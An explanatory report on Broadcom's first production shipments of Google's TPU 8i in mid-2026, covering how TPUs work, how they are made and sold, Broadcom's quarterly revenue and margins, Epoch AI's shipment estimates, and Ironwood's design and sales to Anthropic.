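# The first shipments of Google's TPU v8i, reported by Broadcom in September 2026

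## Google's TPUs and Broadcom's part in making them

On 2 September 2026 Broadcom, an American semiconductor company, reported its results for the three months to 2 August. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that Broadcom "began production shipments" of a new AI chip for Google that quarter, while still delivering the previous chip, Ironwood, in high volume, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Broadcom calls the new chip TPU v8i, though Google's name for it is TPU 8i. Production shipments are deliveries of finished chips for use rather than test samples, and can be of any size.

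### What a TPU does

A Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for the arithmetic of neural networks. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* notes that a TPU, unlike an ordinary processor, cannot run a word processor or execute a bank transaction. A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by a table of other numbers called weights, and adds up the products. Such a table is a matrix, so most of the computation is matrix multiplication.

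Google started the TPU project in 2013, when it projected that three minutes of voice search per person per day would force it to double its data centres. The first chip was in use in 2015, after 15 months of development. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the chip ran Google's own applications 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and graphics chips of its day.

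That chip had at its centre a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, 65,536 in all. Engineers call such a grid a systolic array, after the heartbeat. The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* recounts that H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson set out the idea in 1978 and likened each processor to a heart that pumps data in and out at a regular beat.

A grid of two rows and two columns shows how this works. Suppose the chip has to compute a×w1 + b×w3 and a×w2 + b×w4, where a and b are inputs and w1 to w4 are weights. It first loads one weight into each cell, w1 and w2 in the top row and w3 and w4 in the bottom row. On the first beat, a enters the top-left cell, which computes a×w1, sends the product down and sends a to the right. On the second beat, b enters the bottom-left cell, which computes b×w3 and adds the product from above, completing the first result. On the same beat, the top-right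 cell computes a×w2 and sends it down. On the third beat, b reaches the bottom-right cell, which adds b×w4 to that product, completing the second result.

No cell has written an intermediate result to memory, and the chip has fetched each input only once. In the full-size grid, 256 inputs feed 65,536 multiplications. The saving is mostly in energy, because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic.

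Google Cloud contrasts this with the graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI, whose thousands of arithmetic units must access registers or shared memory for every calculation. That contrast overstates the difference between current chips. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) observe in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that most AI accelerators now contain systolic arrays, either included from the start or added later.

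### Training and inference

Training sets the network's weights. The network works through a very large number of examples, and the software corrects the weights a little after each batch. This takes many chips working together for a long time. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre. About 93% of the machines' potential throughput went into useful progress, and the rest was lost to failures and recovery.

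Inference is the use of the finished network, whose weights no longer change, to produce answers. Somebody is usually waiting for the answer, so the speed of each response matters as well as the total volume of work. Memory often limits the speed of inference. On the first TPU, which did only inference, four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues measured in 2017 were limited by how fast the chip could fetch data, which left the multipliers idle part of the time. Reinforcement learning combines inference, in which a model attempts a task, with training, in which it learns from the scores. Google offers TPU 8i for inference and reinforcement learning.

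### Memory, number formats and pods

A TPU uses two main kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor and holds the model's weights and working data. Ironwood has eight stacks totaling 192 gibibytes and can read them at 7,300 gigabytes per second, or the entire memory about 35 times a second. SRAM is small, very fast memory on the processor itself. Ironwood's two main cores have 128 mebibytes of it, less than a thousandth of the HBM capacity. SRAM circuits have shrunk more slowly than other circuits as manufacturing has improved, so on-chip memory only quadrupled between 2017 and 2025, while the peak speed of a TPU rose a hundredfold.

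A chip's speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats of 8 and 4 bits. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values and four bits only 16, so FP4 rounds much more coarsely, but it allows smaller multipliers and the weights take up less memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes in FP8 and about 500 in FP4. Ironwood performs 4,614 trillion operations per second in FP8, twice its 16-bit rate. One chip's FP4 speed is therefore not directly comparable to another's FP8 speed.

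Large models need more memory and computing power than one chip has, so Google uses its own high-speed links to join TPUs into a pod, which works as one machine. A full Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips. Cloud customers usually rent part of a pod, which Google calls a slice.

### The generations since 2015

The basic design has changed little since the second generation. Most of the growth has come from more multipliers, more memory and larger pods.

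| Generation | Year | Purpose | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 2015 | Inference | First chip, with 8-bit whole-number arithmetic |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | Training and inference | HBM, 16-bit floating point, pods of 256 chips |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | Training and inference | Liquid cooling, pods of 1,024 chips |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | Training; a "lite" version for inference | Optical switches between racks, pods of 4,096 chips |
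| TPU v5p and v5e | 2023 | Large-scale training (v5p); lower-cost work (v5e) | Three times the HBM of v4 and pods of 8,960 chips (v5p) |
| Trillium (v6) | 2024 | Mainly inference | Multiplier grids four times as large |
| Ironwood (v7) | 2025 | Training and inference | FP8, pods of 9,216 chips |
| TPU 8t and TPU 8i | 2026 | Training (8t); inference and reinforcement learning (8i) | Separate chips for the two kinds of work |

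The purpose labels are approximate. Jouppi and colleagues describe Trillium in their 2026 paper as focused on inference, while Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, also offers it for training. In mid-November 2026 the same page listed Ironwood as generally available and both of the 2026 chips in the table as "Coming soon". By then, Broadcom had been shipping TPU 8i to Google for more than three months.

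### From Google's design to the data centre

A new TPU takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy. Google's engineers begin with the architecture, which includes the number and size of the chip's multiplier grids, the amount of memory, the number formats it supports and how many links it has to other chips. They also write the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the hardware.

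A design partner turns the chip's architecture into a physical layout that a factory can make, with a place for every circuit and wire, and checks that signals arrive on time and that the chip stays within its power limits. Broadcom has been that partner for most of the TPU's history, but for TPU 8t it is MediaTek of Taiwan. Broadcom also contributes its own circuits. The most important are the high-speed connections known as SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), which a pod of thousands of chips depends on. They turn the many parallel signals inside a chip into a fast stream over a few wires and back again at the other end.

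Broadcom then manages manufacturing, which it buys from outside companies. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, prints the circuits on 12-inch silicon wafers, each of which yields dozens of usable AI dies, the bare pieces of silicon. *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's explanation of how it estimates chip production, puts the price of a wafer from TSMC's 3-nanometre process at about $20,000. Testing and cutting the finished wafers takes one to four weeks. TSMC then packages the dies using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which mounts them side by side with the HBM stacks on a common base with very dense wiring. An Ironwood package holds two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. This step can't start until the HBM is on hand, so a memory shortage delays finished processors.

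Packaging, final assembly and testing together take around eight weeks. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that a wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip ships, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. With a ten-week lag, a TPU 8i that Broadcom shipped on the last day of the quarter would have come from a wafer that TSMC finished in late May. Epoch AI's assumption is for AI chips in general, and a new design may well take longer.

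Some defective chips pass the standard factory checks but occasionally return a wrong number without any error message. Ironwood's matrix unit contains a test circuit that looks for such faults at the factory, during the chip's first days of running in the data centre, and later in service.

TPU pods have been faster to install since the fourth generation. Google could not use a TPU v3 pod until all 1,024 chips and every cable were in place and working, so one late component delayed the whole pod. Optical switches now connect the racks, and Google can start using each group of 64 chips as soon as it is ready. A full Ironwood pod has 144 of these groups.

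Google can't use the chips until a data centre is ready for them. *TPUv7*, an analysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that Google's main bottleneck in late 2025 was electric power. It blamed slow contracting, because Google could take up to three years to sign an agreement with a new data-centre supplier. Tan also told analysts in September that Broadcom's forecast reflects the availability of data-centre sites, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The number of chips shipped is therefore higher than the number in use, and neither company publishes the difference.

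### What Broadcom sells

The TPU is what Broadcom calls an XPU, an AI accelerator that it makes for a single customer. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom and pays a margin that Patel and colleagues call hefty, though much smaller than the one Nvidia earns on its systems. The price also covers TSMC's charges and Broadcom's design work and connection circuits.

Broadcom's accounts fit this division of labour. Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter and spent only $532 million on property, plant and equipment, although its chips require some of the most expensive factories in the world. It lists its dependence on contract manufacturing among the risks to its business.

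Broadcom sometimes sells TPUs in finished racks rather than as bare chips. According to SemiAnalysis, in the first phase of an agreement with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Broadcom was to supply 400,000 Ironwoods in finished racks for about $10 billion. That is about $25,000 per chip, including the rack and everything in it. Fluidstack took on the setup, cabling and acceptance tests at the site. Because TPU revenue can come from either bare chips or whole racks, outsiders have to guess the mix to estimate how many chips were sold.

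### Two ways to measure an order

Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power when each generation is several times faster than the last. Analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. Epoch AI bases the conversion on each chip's maximum 8-bit speed. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, which is about 2.5 per chip. The unit leaves out memory size, memory speed and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, so it is less suited to an inference chip such as TPU 8i.

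Buyers and sellers more often measure capacity in gigawatts, based on the electric power that the installed systems draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with Google covered up to a million TPUs and well over a gigawatt, which implies at least 1,000 watts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. The measure is convenient because data centres run short of power, but it doesn't determine how many chips are installed or how fast they are. A gigawatt of newer, more efficient chips does more computing than a gigawatt of older ones, and two companies may differ on whether to include cooling in the total.

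## What Broadcom reported for May to July 2026, and how many chips shipped

Broadcom publishes its sales in dollars, so any count of the TPUs it shipped between 4 May and 2 August 2026 is an outside estimate. The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, which starts from Broadcom's revenue. Less information is available for TPU 8i, because Tan's prepared remarks to analysts included no unit count, price or revenue for it.

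### What Tan said about the two TPUs

Broadcom's press release of 2 September refers only to "custom AI accelerators and networking" and does not mention TPUs. The details about individual chips come from the conference call later that day, which StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026) transcribes in English and Chinese.

Tan told analysts that Broadcom had delivered Ironwood "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google" during the quarter. He said the company also "began production shipments of the next generation TPU version 8i for Google". Constellation Research quotes the same passage. Tan used the phrase "high volume" only for Ironwood. He did not say when the TPU 8i shipments began, so they could have started at any time from May to the end of July.

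In the following quarter, from 3 August to 1 November, Broadcom expected to "ramp up high volume shipments of the TPU version 8i to Google" and to accelerate deliveries of Ironwood to Anthropic. Calling the May-to-July deliveries of TPU 8i "volume shipments" would therefore overstate what Tan reported.

Tan used similar language for Broadcom's other customers. He said Broadcom had "shipped" Jalapeño, the first chip it developed with OpenAI, and expected "production shipments" of MTIA, Meta's accelerator, in the next quarter. Like his statement about TPU 8i, these remarks described a stage that the product had reached or would soon reach. The TPU 8i statement was also the basis for Tan's remark that Broadcom was ahead of MediaTek's TPU 8t, but it doesn't show whether Google received hundreds of chips or tens of thousands.

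### The quarter's AI revenue

Broadcom's AI chip revenue for the quarter was $16.7 billion, up 221% from a year earlier and 54% from the previous quarter, for which Telecompaper's *Broadcom Q2 semiconductor revenue from AI climbs 143%* gives $10.8 billion. XPUs brought in 73% of the total, or about $12.2 billion, and networking chips brought in the remaining $4.5 billion or so.

The $12.2 billion is the closest figure Broadcom gives to TPU sales, but it also includes money from OpenAI for Jalapeño and may include money from other customers. Broadcom has six XPU customers and doesn't publish the split between them.

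Tan also told analysts that XPU shipments were "up over 3.5 times year on year". This probably refers to the chips' value rather than their number, because XPU revenue grew by a similar amount. The 221% increase implies that AI revenue was about $5.2 billion a year earlier. Broadcom put the XPU share at 65% in that quarter, according to Epoch AI, so XPU revenue was about $3.4 billion and has since grown about 3.6 times.

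The number of chips probably grew less than revenue, because TPUs have become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $4,100 for a Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, and pays about $12,000 for an Ironwood. In its model, Broadcom was only starting to switch from Trillium to Ironwood in the summer of 2025. Chips and revenue could both have grown about 3.5 times only if the average price had stayed the same through that switch.

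Broadcom forecast AI revenue of $21.7 billion for the quarter to 1 November, $5 billion more than in the previous quarter. The increase includes the TPU 8i ramp, but also more Ironwoods for Anthropic, continued deliveries of Jalapeño, the first production shipments of MTIA and more networking equipment. Sales of the TPU 8i could still exceed $5 billion if Google took it in place of Ironwoods that it would otherwise have bought.

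Broadcom held $4.5 billion of inventory on 2 August, up from $2.3 billion nine months earlier, which is consistent with preparing to ship more. Its chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, linked the inventory to strong demand for semiconductors. The figure covers parts and products of every kind, so it is weak evidence about any single chip.

### How memory lowers the gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. Broadcom's was 75% in the quarter, down from 77% in the previous one, and the company forecast about 73% for the next. These adjusted figures leave out some costs, including stock-based pay and the cost of past acquisitions. Under standard accounting rules, the quarter's margin was 69%.

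Thuener attributed the forecast decline to a growing share of XPUs "with their increasing memory content". In a hypothetical example based on Epoch AI's estimates for Ironwood, a chip costs Broadcom $5,000 to make and sells for $12,000, so the gross profit is $7,000, or 58% of the price. If the next version needs another $1,000 of HBM and Broadcom passes on that cost without a markup, the chip costs $6,000 and sells for $13,000. Broadcom still earns $7,000, but this is only 54% of the price.

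To keep the margin at 58%, Broadcom would have to charge $2,400 for the extra $1,000 of memory. Thuener's explanation therefore implies that Broadcom earns a lower margin on memory than on the rest of the chip. The same applies if memory makers raise their prices and the amount of memory per chip stays the same.

Epoch AI puts the usual cost of HBM at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so Ironwood's memory would cost roughly $2,000 to $4,000, out of an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 for the whole chip. TPU 8i has more memory than Ironwood, so the margin should fall further as its shipments grow.

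Up to July, however, memory had little visible effect. Most of the decline in Broadcom's margin came from chips making up a larger share of revenue, since they have a lower gross margin than infrastructure software, which earns 94%. Thuener first gave the chip segment's margin as 76% and corrected this to 67% later in the call. The press release supports the correction. Software accounts for about $8.2 billion of the $22.2 billion adjusted gross profit, and the remaining $14 billion is 67% of chip revenue.

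Software's share of Broadcom's revenue fell from 43% in the third quarter of 2025 to 30% in the third quarter of 2026. Software has a 94% margin and chips have a 67% margin, so this shift alone would lower Broadcom's overall margin by about 3.5 points. The overall margin fell by 3.4 points, so the chip segment's own margin can hardly have changed.

Broadcom forecasts a company margin of 73% for the next quarter. If the software margin stays at 94%, that implies about 66% for chips, one point lower than before. Growing shipments of chips with more memory would fit this drop, but the difference is small enough to come from rounding in the forecast.

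Tan urged analysts to look at operating margin, which also accounts for research and administrative expenses. It rose over the year from 65.5% to 67.9% because revenue grew much faster than those expenses. A chip with more memory can lower Broadcom's gross margin and still add to its profit.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 TPUs

In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 4 November, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimated the total for the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents. That was about 65% more chips than in the second quarter, with twice the combined computing power. Across all the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks, the computing power sold per quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

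The 65% increase implies about 485,000 TPUs in the second quarter. The table sets the estimates beside Broadcom's results and its forecast.

| | Second quarter (to 3 May) | Third quarter (to 2 August) | Fourth quarter (to 1 November), forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $22.2 billion | $29.6 billion | $34.8 billion |
| AI chip revenue | $10.8 billion | $16.7 billion | $21.7 billion |
| Adjusted gross margin | 77% | 75% | about 73% |
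| TPUs shipped, by Epoch AI's estimate | about 485,000 | about 800,000 | – |
| Computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate | about 1 million H100-equivalents | about 2 million H100-equivalents | – |
| Broadcom's description of TPU 8i shipments | – | "began production shipments" | "ramp up high volume shipments" |

The table treats Epoch AI's quarters as Broadcom's fiscal quarters, which is probably right but not certain. Epoch AI's chip estimates are part of its *AI Chip Sales* database, which uses calendar quarters and converts Broadcom's figures by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. But almost two-thirds of the calendar quarter from July to September falls after 2 August, and Broadcom had given only a forecast for that period when the estimate came out.

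Epoch AI generally estimates TPU shipments by multiplying Broadcom's AI revenue by the XPU share and by Google's share of XPU sales, then dividing by the average price of a TPU. Broadcom supplies the first two numbers, but Epoch AI has to estimate Google's share and the average price.

Epoch AI estimates a chip's price by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of making the chip, which includes the processor dies, the HBM, TSMC's packaging, and smaller items such as the circuit board, power delivery and testing. It assumes a gross margin of about 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. At 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. For Ironwood, this gives a price of $9,800 to $14,700, with a median of $12,000. Other published estimates for Ironwood range from $8,000 to $13,000.

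Google's share is harder to estimate. In 2024, Epoch AI could subtract Meta's disclosed spending from Broadcom's XPU revenue and treat most of the rest as Google's. For 2026, it cites HSBC's forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue.

With these inputs, Google's 78% of $12.2 billion is $9.5 billion, which buys about 790,000 TPUs at $12,000 each, very close to the published estimate of 800,000. Epoch AI may have used different values in November, but the calculation shows that its estimate is reasonable even if every chip was an Ironwood.

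The estimate depends heavily on two uncertain inputs. At $9,800 per chip, $9.5 billion would buy 970,000 TPUs, but only 650,000 at $14,700. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's database run from about the median divided by 1.5 to the median multiplied by 1.5. If that holds here, the true number is probably between about 530,000 and 1.2 million.

The 65% growth rate is probably more reliable than the total. If Epoch AI has set the price of an Ironwood too high, its counts for both quarters are too low, and the error largely cancels out in the growth rate. That rate is also plausible given Broadcom's revenue. XPUs have usually made up 65% to 70% of Broadcom's AI sales. If they did in the second quarter, XPU revenue grew by between 61% and 74% in the third.

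### What the revenue allows

Dividing all $12.2 billion by 800,000 chips gives about $15,000 per TPU. This is a rough upper limit on the average price, since part of the revenue came from other XPUs. Epoch AI's median estimate of $12,000 for Ironwood is below that limit and would leave about $2.6 billion for everything else. This check can reveal an inconsistency but can't independently confirm the number of chips, because Epoch AI's method starts from the same revenue.

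The top of the range, 1.2 million TPUs, looks unlikely. At that volume, the average price could not have been higher than about $10,200, even if Broadcom had sold no other XPUs that quarter. That price is close to the lowest that Epoch AI considers plausible for Ironwood, and it assumes no revenue from Jalapeño. At the low end, 530,000 TPUs at $12,000 each would account for only $6.4 billion, so either the chips cost more or other customers bought nearly half of the XPUs by value.

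Anthropic's purchases complicate the price estimate because, by SemiAnalysis's figures, Broadcom receives about $25,000 for each Ironwood chip in a finished rack, well above the $15,000 ceiling on the average price per chip. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) gives matching figures.

Both prices can be right if racks made up a small enough part of the quarter's deliveries. Suppose all XPU revenue came from TPUs, some sold in racks at $25,000 per chip and the rest as bare chips at $12,000. For 800,000 TPUs to bring in $12.2 billion, about 200,000 would have been in racks. Any XPU revenue from Jalapeño would lower the number in racks. If Broadcom delivered more TPUs in racks than this and counted the racks' full value as XPU revenue, it must have shipped fewer than 800,000 TPUs.

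Epoch AI built its price model for a period when Google was the only direct buyer, and it notes in its database that sales to outside customers such as Anthropic will require an adjustment. Tan now counts Anthropic as a separate XPU customer, so Google's share of Broadcom's XPU revenue no longer equals the TPU's share.

### Whether the estimate shows how many were TPU 8i

The estimate averages 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, while Epoch AI rates Ironwood at about 2.3, so Broadcom's shipments seem to have included some more powerful chips. The only newer TPU it reported shipping was TPU 8i.

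The numbers are too rounded to support this. If "roughly 800,000" means 750,000 to 850,000, and "2 million" means 1.9 to 2.1 million, the average could be anywhere from 2.2 to 2.8. The average for a quarter in which Broadcom shipped only Ironwoods would fall within that range.

Calculating TPU 8i's share of the shipments would require a rating for the chip, even if the average were exactly 2.5. If it counted as 4 H100-equivalents, it would need to make up about 12% of the shipments to raise the average from 2.3 to 2.5. The share would be nearly 30% at a rating of 3 and two-thirds at 2.6, and two-thirds is hard to reconcile with Tan's description of shipments that had only begun. Epoch AI's general method, which predates the November estimate, includes prices for TPUs up to Ironwood but has no price or production share for TPU 8i.

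Josh You attributes the doubling of computing power to "a shift to more powerful chips". TPU 8i may have contributed, but Ironwood alone could account for most of the shift. In the second quarter, Broadcom shipped about 1 million H100-equivalents across 485,000 chips, an average of 2.1 per chip, which is less than Ironwood's rating. Broadcom was therefore probably still shipping some older TPUs in the spring, and replacing those with Ironwoods would raise the average in the summer.

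This kind of assumption has affected Epoch AI's estimates of computing power before. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI concluded in January that Google moves to new TPU generations faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Together with a change to Broadcom's assumed margins, this raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only about 5%. The figure of 800,000 chips is therefore probably more reliable than the 2 million H100-equivalents.

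Epoch AI has found that TPU production usually switches from one generation to the next with little overlap, whereas Nvidia's changeovers take several quarters. Ironwood took over more slowly. In Epoch AI's model, it made up a minority of production in its first quarter, the third of 2025, and the large increase came in 2026. Broadcom also plans an overlap between Ironwood and TPU 8i in the autumn, with more Ironwoods going to Anthropic while Google receives TPU 8i in volume.

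### Forecasts for all of 2026

Analysts' forecasts for the year are higher than this pace suggests. A supply-chain survey by the Japanese bank Mizuho put TPU shipments at about 2.4 million in 2025 and 4.3 million in 2026, according to 龙's June 2026 article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”*. Peddie reports in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that production forecasts for 2026 rose from about 2 million to about 4 million.

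Mizuho's figure of 2.4 million chips for 2025 fits Epoch AI's data well. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs that year, which would be a little over $5,000 per chip. That is between Epoch AI's prices for Trillium and the larger TPU v5p, the two chips that made up most of the year's production in its model.

The 2026 figure of 4.3 million TPUs is harder to match. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million in the second and third quarters together, which would leave 3 million for the other two. Broadcom expected AI revenue of $58 billion for its full fiscal year. If XPUs make up 73% of that and Google accounts for 78% of XPU sales, TPUs bring in about $33 billion. At $12,000 each, that is about 2.75 million chips. To reach 4.3 million, the average price would have to be about $7,700, which is possible only if Broadcom is still selling many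 older, cheaper TPUs or if Ironwood costs much less than Epoch AI believes.

Part of the gap may come from what each forecast counts. Broadcom's fiscal year ended on 1 November, while a forecast for calendar 2026 includes the rest of November and December, when shipments should be higher than they were a year earlier. A forecast of all TPUs also includes any that MediaTek supplies, and production forecasts count chips some weeks before delivery. These differences could plausibly add several hundred thousand chips, but are unlikely to add a million and a half.

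Mizuho's survey also calls for caution. Its forecast for 2028 was more than 35 million TPUs, although Mizuho's own model had given about 7 million. According to 龙, the research firm Counterpoint expected only about 15 million custom AI chips that year from all the large cloud companies combined. The survey's 2026 forecast is much less extreme and close to the one Peddie reports, but Broadcom's revenue fits a total closer to 3 million.

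Broadcom is due to report its fourth-quarter results on 9 December 2026. Until then, the high-volume ramp of TPU 8i remains Tan's September forecast.

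## Ironwood, the TPU that shipped in high volume

Ironwood probably made up most of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped from May to July 2026. It is also the first TPU that an outside company has bought in whole racks rather than rented from Google. Google offers it for both inference and large-scale training, although Google's *Ironwood* (2025) introduced it as the first TPU designed specifically for inference. That label is also loose because the original TPU of 2015 did only inference.

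### Two dies and their memory

Ironwood is the first TPU with two compute dies, or chiplets, in one package. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, each chiplet has one main core (the TensorCore), two smaller SparseCores and 96 gibibytes of HBM. The earlier v4 and v5p also had two main cores, but these appeared to software as one large core with a single memory. Ironwood's chiplets appear as two devices, so a program has to divide its work between them. The link between the chiplets is six times as fast as a link to a neighbouring chip. Google made the change to lower manufacturing costs. Smaller dies are generally cheaper because a defect spoils less of the wafer.

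In theory, using FP8 instead of 16-bit numbers doubles the chip's speed to 4,614 trillion operations per second (about 4.6 petaFLOPS). Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood) performance optimizations* puts the speedup in real training at about 1.3 times, presumably because much of a training step is not matrix multiplication.

Memory grew more than 16-bit arithmetic did between Trillium, the previous generation, and Ironwood. The links between chips grew much less.

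| Per chip, except the last row | Trillium | Ironwood | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 918 trillion | 2,307 trillion | 2.5 times |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 918 trillion | 4,614 trillion | 5 times |
| HBM capacity | 32 GiB | 192 GiB | 6 times |
| HBM bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 7,380 GB/s | 4.5 times |
| Bandwidth to other chips, both directions | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s | 1.5 times |
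| Chips in the largest pod | 256 | 9,216 | 36 times |

Even so, memory bandwidth can limit Ironwood in inference. The chip can perform about 625 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. An FP8 weight takes up one byte, and generating each user's next word requires one multiplication and one addition with that weight. The chip would therefore have to serve roughly 310 users at once, reading each weight once for all of them, before arithmetic became the limit. This calculation leaves out the stored context of each conversation, which the chip also has to read.

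Ironwood has 128 megabytes of on-chip SRAM. Google's tuning guide lists only 64, probably because it counts a single chiplet, which software treats as a device. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that TPU 8i has 384 megabytes, three times as much as the previous generation, which supports the larger figure.

The four SparseCores handle work that is poorly suited to a multiplier grid. Google designed them for recommendation systems, which look up a few rows at a time in enormous tables of numbers that represent users, products or videos. On Ironwood they also manage the exchange of data between chips while the TensorCores keep calculating. *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)* (Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues) reports that, on 64 chips, moving these exchanges to the SparseCores cut the time per training step by 22% for a model with fewer than 20 billion weights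 and by 15% for one with 110 billion. With very long inputs, the reduction for the smaller model was only 5%.

### The torus and the pod

Ironwood's network is a three-dimensional torus. The chips form a grid in which each has six neighbours: left and right, front and back, above and below. A chip at the edge of the grid connects to the one at the opposite edge, so every row closes into a ring.

The building block is a cube of 4 by 4 by 4 chips, which fills one rack. Patel and colleagues explain that the links inside the cube are copper and those that leave it are optical. Each of the six faces has 16 chips, so a rack has 96 optical links. A full pod of 144 racks has 13,824 optical links, all connected by 48 optical switches with 288 ports each. These switches redirect the light without turning it into an electrical signal. Google can reset them to combine racks from different parts of a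 data centre and leave out a faulty one.

The links are slow compared with the chip's arithmetic. Jajoo and colleagues calculate that Ironwood can perform about 11,500 operations in the time it takes to send one byte along one axis of the torus. This affects how engineers divide a model among chips. Splitting each matrix across four chips keeps them busy only if the model's widest layers exceed about 46,000 values (4 × 11,500). Those of Llama 3 70B, a widely used open model, have 28,672. For most models, the engineers therefore prefer methods that exchange data less often.

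Google rates a full pod at 42.5 exaFLOPS, where one exaFLOPS is a million trillion operations per second. The figure is simply the peak rate of one chip multiplied by the number of chips:

9,216 × 4,614 trillion = 42,522,624 trillion operations per second

Google compared this with the 1.7 exaFLOPS of El Capitan, then the world's largest supercomputer, and claimed more than 24 times the computing power. El Capitan's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic and Ironwood's is for 8-bit, so the ratio means little. The pod's memory is more remarkable, because its chips can directly address 1.77 petabytes of HBM, which Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025), in *Ironwood*, call a record for a shared-memory machine.

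A pod draws nearly 10 megawatts, a little under 1,100 watts per chip. Power demand fluctuates because thousands of chips start and pause together during training. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy report swings of several megawatts within seconds or even milliseconds, and Ironwood has hardware and software features to smooth them.

### From announcement to general availability

Nearly a year passed between Google's announcement of Ironwood and its general release to cloud customers.

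| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Google announces Ironwood at its Cloud Next conference |
| August 2025 | Google's engineers say that large-scale deployment is under way |
| 6 November 2025 | Google promises general availability "in the coming weeks" |
| 24 November 2025 | Google Cloud opens a preview to customers |
| 31 March 2026 | Google Cloud makes Ironwood generally available |
| May to July 2026 | Broadcom delivers Ironwood "in high volume" to Anthropic and Google |

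The November promise comes from *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2025). Despite that title, Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes* show that general availability came almost five months later.

Neither Google nor Broadcom has published a date for the first large delivery. The engineers' statement in August 2025 suggests that Google was receiving Ironwood in substantial numbers by that summer, although in Epoch AI's model it was still a minority of TPU production at the time. The earliest clear report of high-volume deliveries for Anthropic is Tan's, which covers May to July 2026.

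### How Ironwood became a product for outside buyers

Google has rented out TPUs through its cloud service since 2018. On Broadcom's December 2025 earnings call, Tan named Apple, Cohere and Safe Superintelligence as companies that used them this way, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. With Ironwood, customers could also buy the machines and install them in data centres Google does not run.

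Anthropic was the first large buyer. On 11 December, Tan named it as the customer behind a $10 billion order that Broadcom had already disclosed, SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom’s stock falls despite another crushing earnings and revenue beat* (2025) reported. Constellation Research's *Custom AI processors mean Broadcom printed money in Q4* quoted Tan as adding that Anthropic had since placed another order, worth $11 billion, "for delivery in late 2026". Together, the two orders equalled 29% of the $73 billion backlog that Broadcom reported for AI chips and other data-centre parts.

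Tan specified Ironwood racks only for the first order. The second was almost certainly for Ironwood too, because he told analysts in September 2026 that Broadcom was deploying one gigawatt of Ironwood for Anthropic in 2026, with TPU 8i to follow in 2027.

The size of the orders is consistent with that gigawatt. At SemiAnalysis's price of about $25,000 per chip in a finished rack, $21 billion buys 840,000 Ironwoods, which would draw about 0.9 gigawatts at a little under 1,100 watts each. The orders probably cover most or all of the 2026 deployment, although the price of the second order is an assumption.

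Thuener said that Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, had closed a $35 billion tranche of financing for the gigawatt in June 2026, and that the deployment was already under way. Outside investors supply the money, while Broadcom may guarantee part of the equipment's later resale value. The tranche exceeds the two rack orders by $14 billion, which could pay for buildings, power equipment and networking, or for additional chips.

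Anthropic also rents Ironwoods from Google. In November 2025, before Tan disclosed the second order, Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of its planned million TPUs and rent the other 600,000 for $42 billion. That is $70,000 per rented chip, enough for about five years of continuous use at their estimated rate of $1.60 per chip-hour. The rent includes the building, electricity and upkeep, which Anthropic pays for separately when it buys a rack. It isn't clear whether the second order replaced some of the rented chips or raised the total above a million.

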